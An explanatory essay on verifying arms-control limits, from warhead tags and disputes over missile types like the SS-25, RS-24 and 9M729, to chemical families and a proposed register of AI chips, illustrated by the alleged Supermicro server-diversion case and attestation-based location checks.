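Warheads are harder to monitor than missiles because they are much smaller. After the announcement, someone has to make sure the host doesn't drive the extra warheads away, and satellites are less likely to notice a warhead leaving than a missile. Inspectors would also need access to many more rooms. The project didn't work out how to watch the perimeter.

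The host could also leave a dummy warhead beside each tag and hide the real one elsewhere. Alexander Glaser acknowledges in his slides *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (2021) that the Buddy Tag does not address this. DeLand and colleagues suggest seals on containers or radiation measurements on a random sample, which would sacrifice some of the privacy that keeping the tag off the weapon was meant to protect.

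Other critics asked whether Buddy Tags were any better than having each side declare the number of warheads at each site. DeLand and colleagues reply that a correct count at one site doesn't establish the country's total, whereas the number of tags is fixed for the whole country. Their stronger argument is that Buddy Tags could work without site declarations. The tags would be most useful with a government that accepts a limit but refuses to say where its warheads are.

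### Tags that report where they are

Some agreements might limit where weapons are instead of how many there are. After the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, researchers suggested using active tags, which transmit their location, to keep certain Russian missiles east of the Ural Mountains and similar U.S. missiles out of Europe. The inspecting party would watch the host attach each tag to a missile or launcher at a place the host chose. The tag would only have to report whether it was inside or outside the agreed area, so an error of several kilometres would be acceptable. A cheat can feed false signals to a satellite navigation receiver, but the inspecting party could instead locate the tag to within tens of kilometres by picking up its transmissions with several receivers.

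The host would probably want a delay in the reports or the right to switch the tags off. Fetter and Garwin had already warned that switching off the tags in a crisis could look like preparation for war, and might tempt the other side to attack quickly while the last known positions were still roughly right. They preferred tags that transmit at random times, about once every ten days. If crews move the missiles daily, the other side knows the current position of only about a tenth of them.

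An active tag gives information only about the missile it is attached to, and an illegal missile west of the Urals would not have one. In Fetter and Garwin's version for numerical limits, tags would record their own movements. If a satellite photographed a missile on a highway, inspectors could check whether any tag had been there at that time. If none had, the missile was illegal. A careful cheat would keep such a missile out of sight of satellites, so Fetter and Garwin thought this system would probably have to rely on accidents, such as the crash of a train carrying hidden missiles.

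## Disputes over weapon names and types

A serial number or tag identifies a single missile. Before assigning them, the two sides must agree on which types of missile they are limiting, so arms control treaties also list types. These lists matter most when nobody can look inside the weapons. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979, neither let the other inspect its missiles, so they settled many questions about warheads by type. If either side had ever flight-tested a type with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The treaty limited the Soviet RS-18 to six warheads and the RS-20 to ten because those were the largest numbers the Soviet Union had tested on them.

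The United States and the Soviet Union used different names for the same weapons, so the treaty text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives both. For example, the Soviet RS-20 is the American SS-18, and the Tupolev-95 bomber is the Bear.

Renaming a weapon was not supposed to exempt it from treaty limits. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, and it had to give them visible differences showing that they could no longer do a bomber's job. START had a similar requirement for the launch canisters and mobile launchers of different missile types. According to the U.S. government commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, they had to differ in how they worked, and if that difference wasn't visible from outside,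 the owner also had to add one that was.

### SALT II's 5 percent rule

SALT II allowed each side to flight-test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. Any other intercontinental missile had to belong to a type that had flown by 1 May 1979. Both sides could keep modernising existing types, so they needed a rule for when a modernised missile counted as a new type.

A missile was new if it had a different number of stages, or if any stage had switched between liquid and solid fuel. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent. Throw-weight is the useful load of a missile: its reentry vehicles, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys. The limit applied to decreases as well, with exceptions for missiles that carried fewer warheads or less fuel. (The European Union's rule on when a modified AI model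 counts as new needs a threshold too.)

A 5 percent allowance can grow if each version becomes the baseline for the next. Five increases of 5 percent compound to 28 percent. SALT II prevented this by fixing the baseline. For old types, the baseline was the missile as tested by May 1979. For the one new type, it was the missile as of the twenty-fifth launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came earlier.

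But the two sides never recorded the measurements of the old missiles. Their agreed database listed only how many weapons each side had in each category. Soviet engineers knew what their old missiles weighed, while American analysts had to estimate it.

### The SS-25

In early 1983, the Soviet Union began testing a truck-launched missile that it called the RS-12M. It presented the missile as a modernised RS-12, an older weapon that the United States called the SS-13. The United States called the new missile the SS-25 and said it was a second new type. The reporter Bill Gertz (1986) explained that the Soviet Union had already used its allowance of one new type by declaring the rail-mobile SS-X-24.

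Each name was evidence only of what the side that chose it wanted to claim. The M in RS-12M presumably stood for "modernised", while a new number such as SS-25 suggested a new missile.

President Ronald Reagan's January 1984 report to Congress, summarised by the Reagan Library (1984), listed the testing of a second new missile among seven concerns about Soviet compliance. The White House made the formal finding in December 1985 in a secret directive, later released, titled *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985). The directive based the charge on the SS-25's throw-weight, which American analysts had studied through nearly three years of tests. Gertz reported the American claim that the SS-25 carried 50 percent more warhead weight than the SS-13, which would be ten times the allowed increase.

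The Soviet news agency Tass replied that no second new type existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. Time's *A report on arms infractions* reported that Soviet officials also pointed out that the United States was planning two new missiles, the MX and the Midgetman. The point about American plans was weak, because SALT II restricted testing and deploying new types but left both sides free to plan them.

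The two governments agreed on the 5 percent rule but disagreed about the figures to put into it. To use invented figures, suppose the new SS-25 had a throw-weight of 630 kilograms. It would be illegal if the old SS-13 had a throw-weight of 420 kilograms, a 50 percent increase, but legal if the SS-13 had one of 600 kilograms, an increase of exactly 5 percent. For the Soviet position to hold, either the SS-13's throw-weight had to be higher or the SS-25's had to be lower than American analysts believed, and the treaty gave no figure for either missile.

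The Soviet Union also made the new missile, the SS-25, harder to measure by encrypting its telemetry, the performance data a missile radios back during test flights. The White House counted the encryption as a separate violation because it deliberately impeded verification.

The directive also contains an argument that doesn't depend on data about the SS-13. If the SS-25 was an old type, as the Soviet Union maintained, SALT II required its single aimed reentry vehicle to make up at least half of its throw-weight. This rule was meant to stop a country from testing a missile with one small warhead while leaving room for two or three more. The White House judged that the SS-25's reentry vehicle fell below half, so the missile broke the treaty whether it was a new type or an old one.

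I find no public measurements against which an outsider could have checked this.

American officials relied on classified estimates and Soviet officials on figures they hadn't shared, but the American argument was more complete because it covered both possible descriptions of the missile.

The dispute did not stop the Soviet Union from deploying the SS-25. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed in October 1985 that the missile was entering service, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges* quotes him calling it an "unquestionable violation of Soviet assurances". He spoke of assurances because the United States had never ratified SALT II, and both sides were observing it only as a political commitment.

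START made the question irrelevant. The treaty text, which Equipo Nizkor publishes as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, lists the RS-12 and the RS-12M as separate existing types, so neither side had to concede anything about the past.

The new treaty also supplied the missing measurements. Each side declared the dimensions and weights of its missiles in a shared memorandum and exhibited the missiles to the other side's inspectors. The name "RS-12M" now referred to a set of measurements that both governments had. The treaty banned encrypting telemetry on all but a few test flights a year. Under the State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol*, the first seven flights of a new type didn't normally count towards its throw-weight unless one of them had carried a much heavier load than the later flights.

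### The RS-24 Yars

Russia's later missiles show how two governments can draw the line between types in different places. These are the names in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2024* (2024), with the older Topol added for comparison:

| Missile | Russian designation | Western designation |
|---|---|---|
| Topol | RS-12M | SS-25 |
| Topol-M | RS-12M1 and RS-12M2 | SS-27 Mod 1 |
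| Yars | RS-24 | SS-27 Mod 2 |

In the Russian names, the Topol-M is a version of the Topol and the Yars is a new missile, while in the Western names the Topol-M is the new missile and the Yars is a version of it. The disagreement goes back at least to 1995, when an American compliance report, quoted in *From the Archive* (2026), gave the Russian name "RS-12M Variant 2" alongside the American name SS-X-27.

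Russia had a practical reason for where it drew the line between missile types. START counted each Topol as carrying one warhead, and neither side could raise the number for a type or deploy a missile with more warheads than its number. Since the Topol-M was legally a Topol, Russia could not put more than one warhead on it. A new type got its own number, equal to the most reentry vehicles it had carried in tests.

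Even a new type couldn't have any number its owner liked. In most cases, the negotiators set a minimum: 40 percent of the throw-weight, divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on the missile, and rounded down. With a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and 100-kilogram reentry vehicles (the second figure is invented), this gives

0.4 × 1,200 / 100 = 4.8,

so the missile would count as carrying at least four warheads even if its owner had tested it with only three.

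Russia first tested the RS-24 in May 2007. Two months later, Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, wrote on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that it was a Topol-M with a new warhead section. His post, *Is RS-24 a new missile* (2007), gives the measurements Russia had declared for the two older missiles. The throw-weights below follow from his remarks, and the percentages are calculated from the figures.

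| Property | Topol | Topol-M (silo) | Difference | Change that made a new type under START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3% | 10% |
| First-stage length, as measured for this purpose | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −7% | 10% |
| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3% | 5% |
| Launch weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +5% | 10% |
| Throw-weight | about 1,000 kg | about 1,200 kg | +20% | +21%, if first-stage length also changed by 5% |

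The Topol-M stays within every limit, though its throw-weight is within about one percentage point of the maximum. Podvig thought the definition was designed to let the Topol-M pass as a variant of the Topol, which he believed it was not. Under SALT II's 5 percent rule, its throw-weight alone would have made it a new type.

Whether the RS-24 counted as a new type depended on which missile it was compared with. Its first stage already differed enough from the Topol's that, by that comparison, it needed a throw-weight of only 1,210 kilograms to be new, about 10 kilograms more than the Topol-M's. But it apparently had the same first stage as the Topol-M, so no increase in throw-weight could make it new compared with that missile. START's wording favours the comparison with the Topol, because it refers to previously declared types and the Topol-M had never been declared as a type. Podvig, writing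 before Russia's declaration became public, wasn't sure of this.

Russia could also put off the question. While the RS-24 was a prototype, Russia didn't have to assign it a throw-weight or a number of warheads until it had flown 20 times or entered service. START expired in December 2009, and the Bulletin dates the first deployment of the RS-24, also called the Yars, to 2010.

Accounts of the American reaction differ. Podvig wrote that the United States had apparently decided not to challenge the missile. The War Zone's *Russia Tests Modified RS-24 Ballistic Missile With an "Experimental Warhead"* says the United States called the new name an attempt to get around START's limits on warheads. Both accounts may be right if the complaint came later or stayed informal.

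New START removed most of the reason to argue over missile names because it counted actual warheads, whereas START had assigned a fixed number to each missile type. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Russia exhibited the RS-24 Yars to the United States during New START's first year. The Bulletin's estimate for 2024 assigns 816 warheads to 204 Yars missiles. START's rule for the Topol would have counted only 204 warheads on those missiles, but the total under New START did not depend on what Russia called them.

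### The 9M729

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A missile's range is harder to inspect than its diameter. For cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, the treaty defined range as the distance a missile could cover in its standard design mode before running out of fuel.

The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, but only identified it as the 9M729 in late 2017. Until then, according to American officials, Russia denied that any such missile existed. Afterwards, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 and said its range was legal.

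In November 2018, Dan Coats, the U.S. Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to distances below 500. Each kind of test could look legal by itself. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and it allowed ground-launched missiles with short ranges. The American case for a violation depended on both sets of tests involving the same type of missile, because that would mean the missile fired from the mobile launcher could also fly the longer distances.

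Russia answered that the 9M729 was a modernised 9M728, a short-range cruise missile already in service with its Iskander system. On 23 January 2019, the Russian military displayed a launcher and a missile canister to journalists and foreign officers near Moscow, but the United States and several of its allies did not attend. Russian officers said that the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728 because it had a heavier warhead and better guidance, and that its maximum range was 480 kilometres, 10 less than the 9M728's.

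Visitors could see the canister, but its length doesn't reveal how much fuel the missile inside holds or how efficiently the engine burns it. Technicians could have estimated both reasonably well from the fuel tank and the engine, but the display didn't include them. Even if it had, the technicians would have needed to know that the displayed missile was the same as those in the disputed tests and those already deployed.

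The two sides also had no agreed data on the 9M728 to compare it with. The data they had exchanged under the INF Treaty covered missiles the treaty banned, and Russia regarded the 9M728 as not covered. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. So the United States had only its own estimates of the 9M728 when assessing the phrase "a modernised 9M728", much as it had with "a modernised SS-13" 35 years earlier.

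The American case also had a weakness, since the United States didn't publish the flight data and the public had to trust its summary. Its NATO allies did endorse the finding. The United States was demanding that Russia destroy the missiles, so a more thorough display would probably not have satisfied it. It left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and another Ukrainian official said one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and is not a neutral source, but a flight of that length would contradict the range Russia has stated, which a display of the missile could not do.

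### Families of chemicals

Chemicals are much easier to vary than missiles. By changing one group of atoms in a nerve agent, a chemist can produce a different compound with a different name, and it may be just as deadly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has schedules of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. To cover such variants, many entries define a family of chemicals by a common molecular core and the range of groups that may be attached to it, rather than by name. Sarin is listed as an example of one family.

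The Chemical Weapons Convention lists some chemicals as families and gives examples with registry numbers from the Chemical Abstracts Service, which catalogues known substances. Sarin, for example, is 107-44-8. The numbers help customs officers search shipping records, because one compound can have many trade names. But the numbers are only labels, and a family can include compounds that nobody has made and that have no number. One compound can also have several numbers, for instance when some of its atoms are replaced by heavier isotopes. The scientific advisers to the convention's inspectorate have recommended treating a compound as covered whenever its structure fits the family, regardless of its number.

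Inspectors can check the structure themselves by taking a sample, measuring its spectrum (roughly, the pattern of fragments the molecule breaks into) and comparing it with a reference library that the member states have approved. A false name on the drum does not affect the result. The library gives inspectors a description of the reference object that both sides have accepted in advance, which American officials lacked for the SS-13 and the 9M728.

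Chemical structure also sets sharper boundaries than weight does, because a molecule either has the core or lacks it, while a missile can always be made one percent heavier. AI models are closer to missiles in this respect, since a developer can change a model's parameters by as little or as much as it likes.

Even when the schedules list a whole family of chemicals, a chemical just outside the family's definition escapes routine declaration. The convention still bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is in the schedules. To bring more chemicals under declaration and inspection, the members have to amend the schedules. They first did so in 2019, when they added more families of nerve agents after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England.

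## A register of AI chips, and serial numbers moved to dummy servers

Classifying AI chips causes fewer disputes than classifying missiles or nerve agents, because a handful of companies design the chips and publish each chip's specifications. Tracking individual chips is harder because they are small and expensive, and often pass through several countries and owners before anyone switches them on.

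*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments might detect large training runs that break an agreed rule. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Each chip would occasionally log a trace of the weights in its memory, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips for traces of a forbidden run. To draw a fair sample, they would need a list of all the chips.

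### From the factory to the directory

The list begins at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with the fine circuitry needed for efficient AI training, so an international body could plausibly monitor all of them, for example with cameras on the key machines. The plants that cut up the silicon wafers and package the chips are more scattered, so Shavit would make whoever holds a chip responsible if it goes missing before reaching its final owner.

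A directory records each chip's unique number under its owner's name. The manufacturer burns this number into the chip, and inspectors can read it both on the hardware and through software. The owner must report when it sells a chip or when one breaks. If an owner claims to have lost many chips at once, the international body investigates.

New START's database also had an entry for every item, but each side numbered its own missiles. In a chip register, an American company might number chips that a Chinese company owns. The owner couldn't easily issue a second chip with the same number, whereas Russia could have painted 0853 on two missile canisters. But China would have to trust that the American company had not made extra chips and left them off the list, which is one reason to put inspectors in the factories.

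Inspectors name a chip from the directory, and its owner has to produce it. The inspectors compare its burned-in number with the one they asked for, copy its log, and look for signs of tampering with the logging. An owner that doesn't want foreigners in its data centre can take the sensitive storage drives out of the server and send the rest to a neutral site.

The random sample in the first of these steps checks what the chips did and also whether the directory is right about who has them. A company that has secretly resold a chip can't produce it when inspectors ask.

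Shavit's scheme could exempt individuals who buy only a few data-centre chips. Some chips used by companies and laboratories would also have to run without the logging, because these chips are also used for work such as climate modelling. This would last until there is a simple method for distinguishing such work from AI training on the chip. The unlogged chips could still be in the directory, but confirming that one was where it should be would not show what it had computed.

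### Chips sold before there was a register

A register that records chips only as they leave the factory misses every chip that has already left. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of such chips in 2023. He warned that many lacked the necessary security features and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them, but until then, they would prevent inspectors from reliably detecting training runs below a certain size.

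Epoch AI estimates that the world now has about 20 million AI chips, so any new register has to begin with a census. Owners would declare what they have, and inspectors would compare the declarations with old sales records. Chips held by the large cloud companies would probably be easy to count, but a chip that passed through three resellers in 2024 might be harder to account for. An owner that wanted to keep it off the register could claim it had burned out and been scrapped.

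Governments can give chip owners a reason to register their chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which the countries that make advanced chips would sell them only to countries that follow agreed safety rules. It is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear exports only to countries that accept safeguards. New chips soon outperform old ones, so a country that loses access to new ones falls behind even if it has a stockpile.

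The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique ID, and a registry follows it from factory to destruction.
2. Every holder becomes responsible for the chips in its custody, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips must have security hardware, which could include location checks.
4. Countries outside the safety regime can no longer import advanced chips in large quantities.

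Belfield acknowledges that such an agreement would tempt people to smuggle chips, and that countries it disadvantaged would resent it, as some resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also thinks the first phase could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC (which makes Nvidia's chips), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Those six would cover a large share of the chips, but they leave out the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell the servers on. A registry with only these reports would show Nvidia's sale to a server maker but not where the chips went next. Belfield presents the six as a minimum and wants sellers and resellers to report as well. The Supermicro case below suggests that reports from sellers and resellers are essential, because the alleged diversion began after a server maker had made its sale.

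### How many chips inspectors need to check

Shavit gives a formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run, in arithmetic operations (FLOP) | 9.9 × 10^24 |
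| a | Operations one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19, for an H100 |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| C | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| f | Traces each chip logs per day, on average | 0.1 |

It is easiest to read from the inside out. H divided by a is about 115,000, the number of days one H100 would need for the whole run. To finish in 30 days, the owner needs

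115,000 / 30 ≈ 3,800 chips,

or 3.8% of its 100,000. A chip logs a trace about once in ten days, at random moments, so the chance that it logs at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a chance of about

0.038 × 0.95 ≈ 0.036

of containing evidence. From here on, the calculation is the same as Richard Garwin's for finding untagged weapons:

log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.036) ≈ 63 chips a month,

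or about 770 a year.

Shavit's own table gives 771 for the same run spread over a whole year. At that pace, the owner needs only 314 chips, so each check is much less likely to hit one of them. But inspectors get twelve months of checks instead of one. The two effects almost cancel out, so an owner gains very little by training slowly.

Weights saved early in an illegal run look like weights from a smaller, legal one, so a trace counts as evidence only after the run has passed the limit, H. Shavit therefore promises to catch a run only if it reaches twice H. Inspectors who want to enforce a limit of 10^25 operations can set H to half that number, but they will then need roughly twice as many inspections.

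The table shows how many inspections a year are needed for a 90% chance of detection. The first three rows are Shavit's figures, and the last applies his formula to a larger run.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Owner with 100,000 H100s | Owner with ten million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 5 × 10^26 | about 14 | about 1,530 |

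The ten million chips could belong to many companies. A government might make several firms each contribute a few chips to one secret training run, so Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from the whole pool.

For the run in the last row, the calculation over 30 days is

5 × 10^26 / (8.64 × 10^19 × 30) ≈ 193,000 chips.

That is 1.9% of ten million. Because 5% of the chips have no trace, each check has a 1.8% chance of success, and inspectors need about 125 checks a month. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so two inspectors could do the work. For a run of 10^25 on ten million chips three times as fast as the H100, he estimates 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

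The figure of 125 assumes that the chips run at full speed with no waste, which makes the inspectors' task look harder than it is. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would occupy about 480,000 chips, and 50 checks a month would be enough. The figure also assumes, optimistically, that every chip logs as it should, that chips are chosen for inspection truly at random, that no inspection misses a trace or a sign of tampering, and that the directory lists every chip in the run.

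The last assumption is the weakest. If the directory lists 98% of the ten million chips, the missing 200,000 are enough for the entire run, and inspectors could check every listed chip without finding it. The same run spread over a year would need only about 16,000 chips, or 0.16% of the total. So although few inspections are needed, the directory has to be almost complete.

### The Supermicro case

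In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting American AI servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment and states that its contents are allegations. The summary doesn't name the server maker, but Supermicro, a large American manufacturer, has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. The company is not a defendant.

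The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the contractor, whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China without the necessary licence. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

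The release gives no number of chips. At an assumed price of $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips and $2.5 billion about 50,000. The larger number is three times what the year-long run above would need.

Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how the team put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

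The defendants allegedly had thousands of dummy servers, nonworking physical replicas, to show auditors. Some were in a rented warehouse during a Supermicro audit in August 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which enforces the export rules, planned its own check for December. Before that check, prosecutors say, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and packing the dummies into Supermicro boxes. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

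### What Sun admitted, and what remains to be tried

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first, and the judge set the trial for 2 November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. Sun changed his plea to guilty in October. The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, a Reuters report, lists four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, conspiring to smuggle goods, conspiring to defraud the United States, and a count concerning obstruction of justice that was not among the charges announced in March.

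Constantin (2026) adds in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun made a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. So one participant has admitted the conspiracy and his part in it. Both reports take the details of the dummy servers from the indictment, and it isn't clear how many of those details Sun confirmed in court. The hair dryer is still one of the better-supported ones because of the camera images.

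Sun's plea doesn't settle the case against Liaw, who still denies the charges. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial seems not to have started on 2 November. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it was postponed to March 2027 because Liaw's lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that might matter for the defence. The evidence for the new date is thin. But Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, published after 13 November, still describes the allegations as not established in court, so there was apparently no verdict by then.

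Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained that Supermicro had given it only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

### What the stickers failed to bind

The serial numbers on the dummies may well have been genuine, but they were on the wrong objects. Warm air softens many kinds of glue, so a hair dryer can often remove a sticker intact. Stickers that couldn't be removed intact would have prevented this, but a sticker on a cardboard box would still identify only the box, not its contents.

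The export rules apply to the chips, which are inside a server packed in a box. An inspector who reads the serial number on the box has to assume it contains the right server, and one who reads the number on the server has to assume the chips are still inside. Both assumptions were false for the dummy servers.

More inspections would not have helped. If Company-1 had sent away 90% of its servers, a single server picked at random would have had a 90% chance of being one of the missing ones. Shavit's formula concerns the number of checks and assumes that each check works.

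An inspector can open a few servers and look for the chips, which takes minutes and needs no new technology. This would expose a hollow replica, but a determined smuggler could fill some of the cases with broken chips.

The power supply is harder to fake. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. At the assumed price, $2.5 billion would buy some 6,000 servers, which would need around 60 megawatts. That is six times the size at which satellites reliably detect a data centre, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. There should have been a very large site somewhere if Company-1 was using its servers. If it was leaving them in a warehouse, it was letting expensive equipment go out of date, and somebody should have asked why. The alleged false leases suggest that the defendants expected this question.

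### Reading the number from a working chip

A better inspection would switch the server on and have each chip report its burned-in number. A dummy server would fail at once because it has no working chips. If a server passes, the inspectors know that the case contains some electronics, and if they also check the number on the chip itself, they have a reasonably good match.

The software reading alone is easy to fake. Serial numbers aren't secret, and a cheap computer inside a replica could display any list its owner typed in. Inspectors would therefore have to bring their own software, but the owner might not want a foreign government's software on a machine that holds its trained models. Taking the storage drives out first, as Shavit suggests, would remove most of the risk to the models.

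Testing the servers mainly takes time and electricity. Few warehouses have enough power to run thousands of servers, but inspectors can choose twenty at random and test them one after another on a bench with a suitable power supply. Servers already running in a data centre have the power they need, but the owner loses computing time whenever it has to interrupt a job for a test.

### Signed replies

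A secret stored in a chip can identify it more reliably than a serial number alone. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a private key, a long number that is supposed never to leave it. The matching public key goes into the directory next to the serial number. An inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the inspector uses the public key to check the signature. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old reply is useless, as with Richard Garwin's electronic tag.

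The technique is called attestation, and Nvidia's H100 already supports it, mostly so that cloud customers can check which chip and software are handling their data. Because a chip can also sign a statement about its software, inspectors could learn whether it is running the approved logging program.

Shavit doesn't think remote attestation would be enough against a government. Hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can get around its protections, and the chip's owner has that access. An attacker who extracts the private key can use any computer to sign in the chip's name. Most of these physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are very difficult to hide, so Shavit combines signed replies with physical inspections. Cheating on a large scale would also be laborious if every chip needed its own attack. A flaw that let attackers extract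 keys through software would be much worse, because they could use it on 10,000 chips almost as easily as on one.

Attestation also requires trust in whoever makes the chips and issues the keys. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that Nvidia had not kept copies of the keys or built in a way to switch off the logging. Shavit recommends publishing the design of the security component so that rival governments can examine it, and several large chip designers have agreed to use a shared open design called Caliptra. Inspectors could check that chips match the published design by taking apart a random sample, as Fetter and Garwin proposed for tags.

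For new chips, the extra hardware costs little because customers want much of it for their own security. For older chips that can't attest, Shavit suggests permanently joining each one to an ordinary processor that can, which would mean finding the chip and working on it by hand.

A valid signature shows that the chip with the right key produced it, but not where that chip is. A dummy server in a warehouse could contain a small computer that passes the inspector's question over the internet to the real chip in China and returns the chip's signed answer.

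### Checking where a chip is

Timing the reply can expose such a relay, as Richard Garwin proposed for radio tags. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose the register lists a chip in Singapore and inspectors have a trusted computer there. If a signed reply comes back within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the computer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

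An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make a distant chip seem near. This suits export controls, because an honest owner only has to show that a chip is close to where it should be. The method also needs no satellite receiver, which would often fail indoors.

Timing can locate a chip accurately only if the chip signs quickly and predictably, because signing time counts as distance. If inspectors allow 20 milliseconds because some chips sign slowly, a chip in Shenzhen that signs quickly will pass. Network congestion also adds delay, which can make an honest owner look suspicious. The method is too coarse near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, which changes the delay by little more than a millisecond.

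Smugglers who extract a chip's key before shipping the chip can also defeat the check by leaving an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer promptly in its place. Many sensitive data centres have no internet connection, so inspectors could check their chips only by visiting or by leaving a trusted device inside the building.

A location check reveals where a chip is, which is a privacy problem for companies and a security problem for armies. To limit this, the trusted computer could report only whether the chip is inside the permitted area, like the tags proposed for keeping Russian missiles east of the Urals. A treaty covering military data centres would probably need this restriction, and some governments would still refuse.

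Another fear is that a chip that responds to outside queries will later be made to accept remote commands. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, had tracking or remote shutdown functions. Nvidia said the chip had no back doors or "kill switches" and argued against building them, because hackers could use them too. That is a strong argument against a remote off switch but a weaker one against a signed reply, which gives whoever sent the query no control over the chip. Any new outside connection would still have to be secured.

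### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after the law took effect to require some form of location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone to another place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The department could also record where each exported chip was and who was using it, which would amount to a national register of exported chips. The act was still a bill in March 2026, when prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges.

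In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including where they are. It uses the chips' attestation features and estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Support begins with the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The software gives an honest company an easy way to show that its chips have stayed where they should be, but a company in the position prosecutors describe for Company-1 would not install it. Its absence would be informative only if sellers made the software a condition of sale and treated any chip that does not report as missing.

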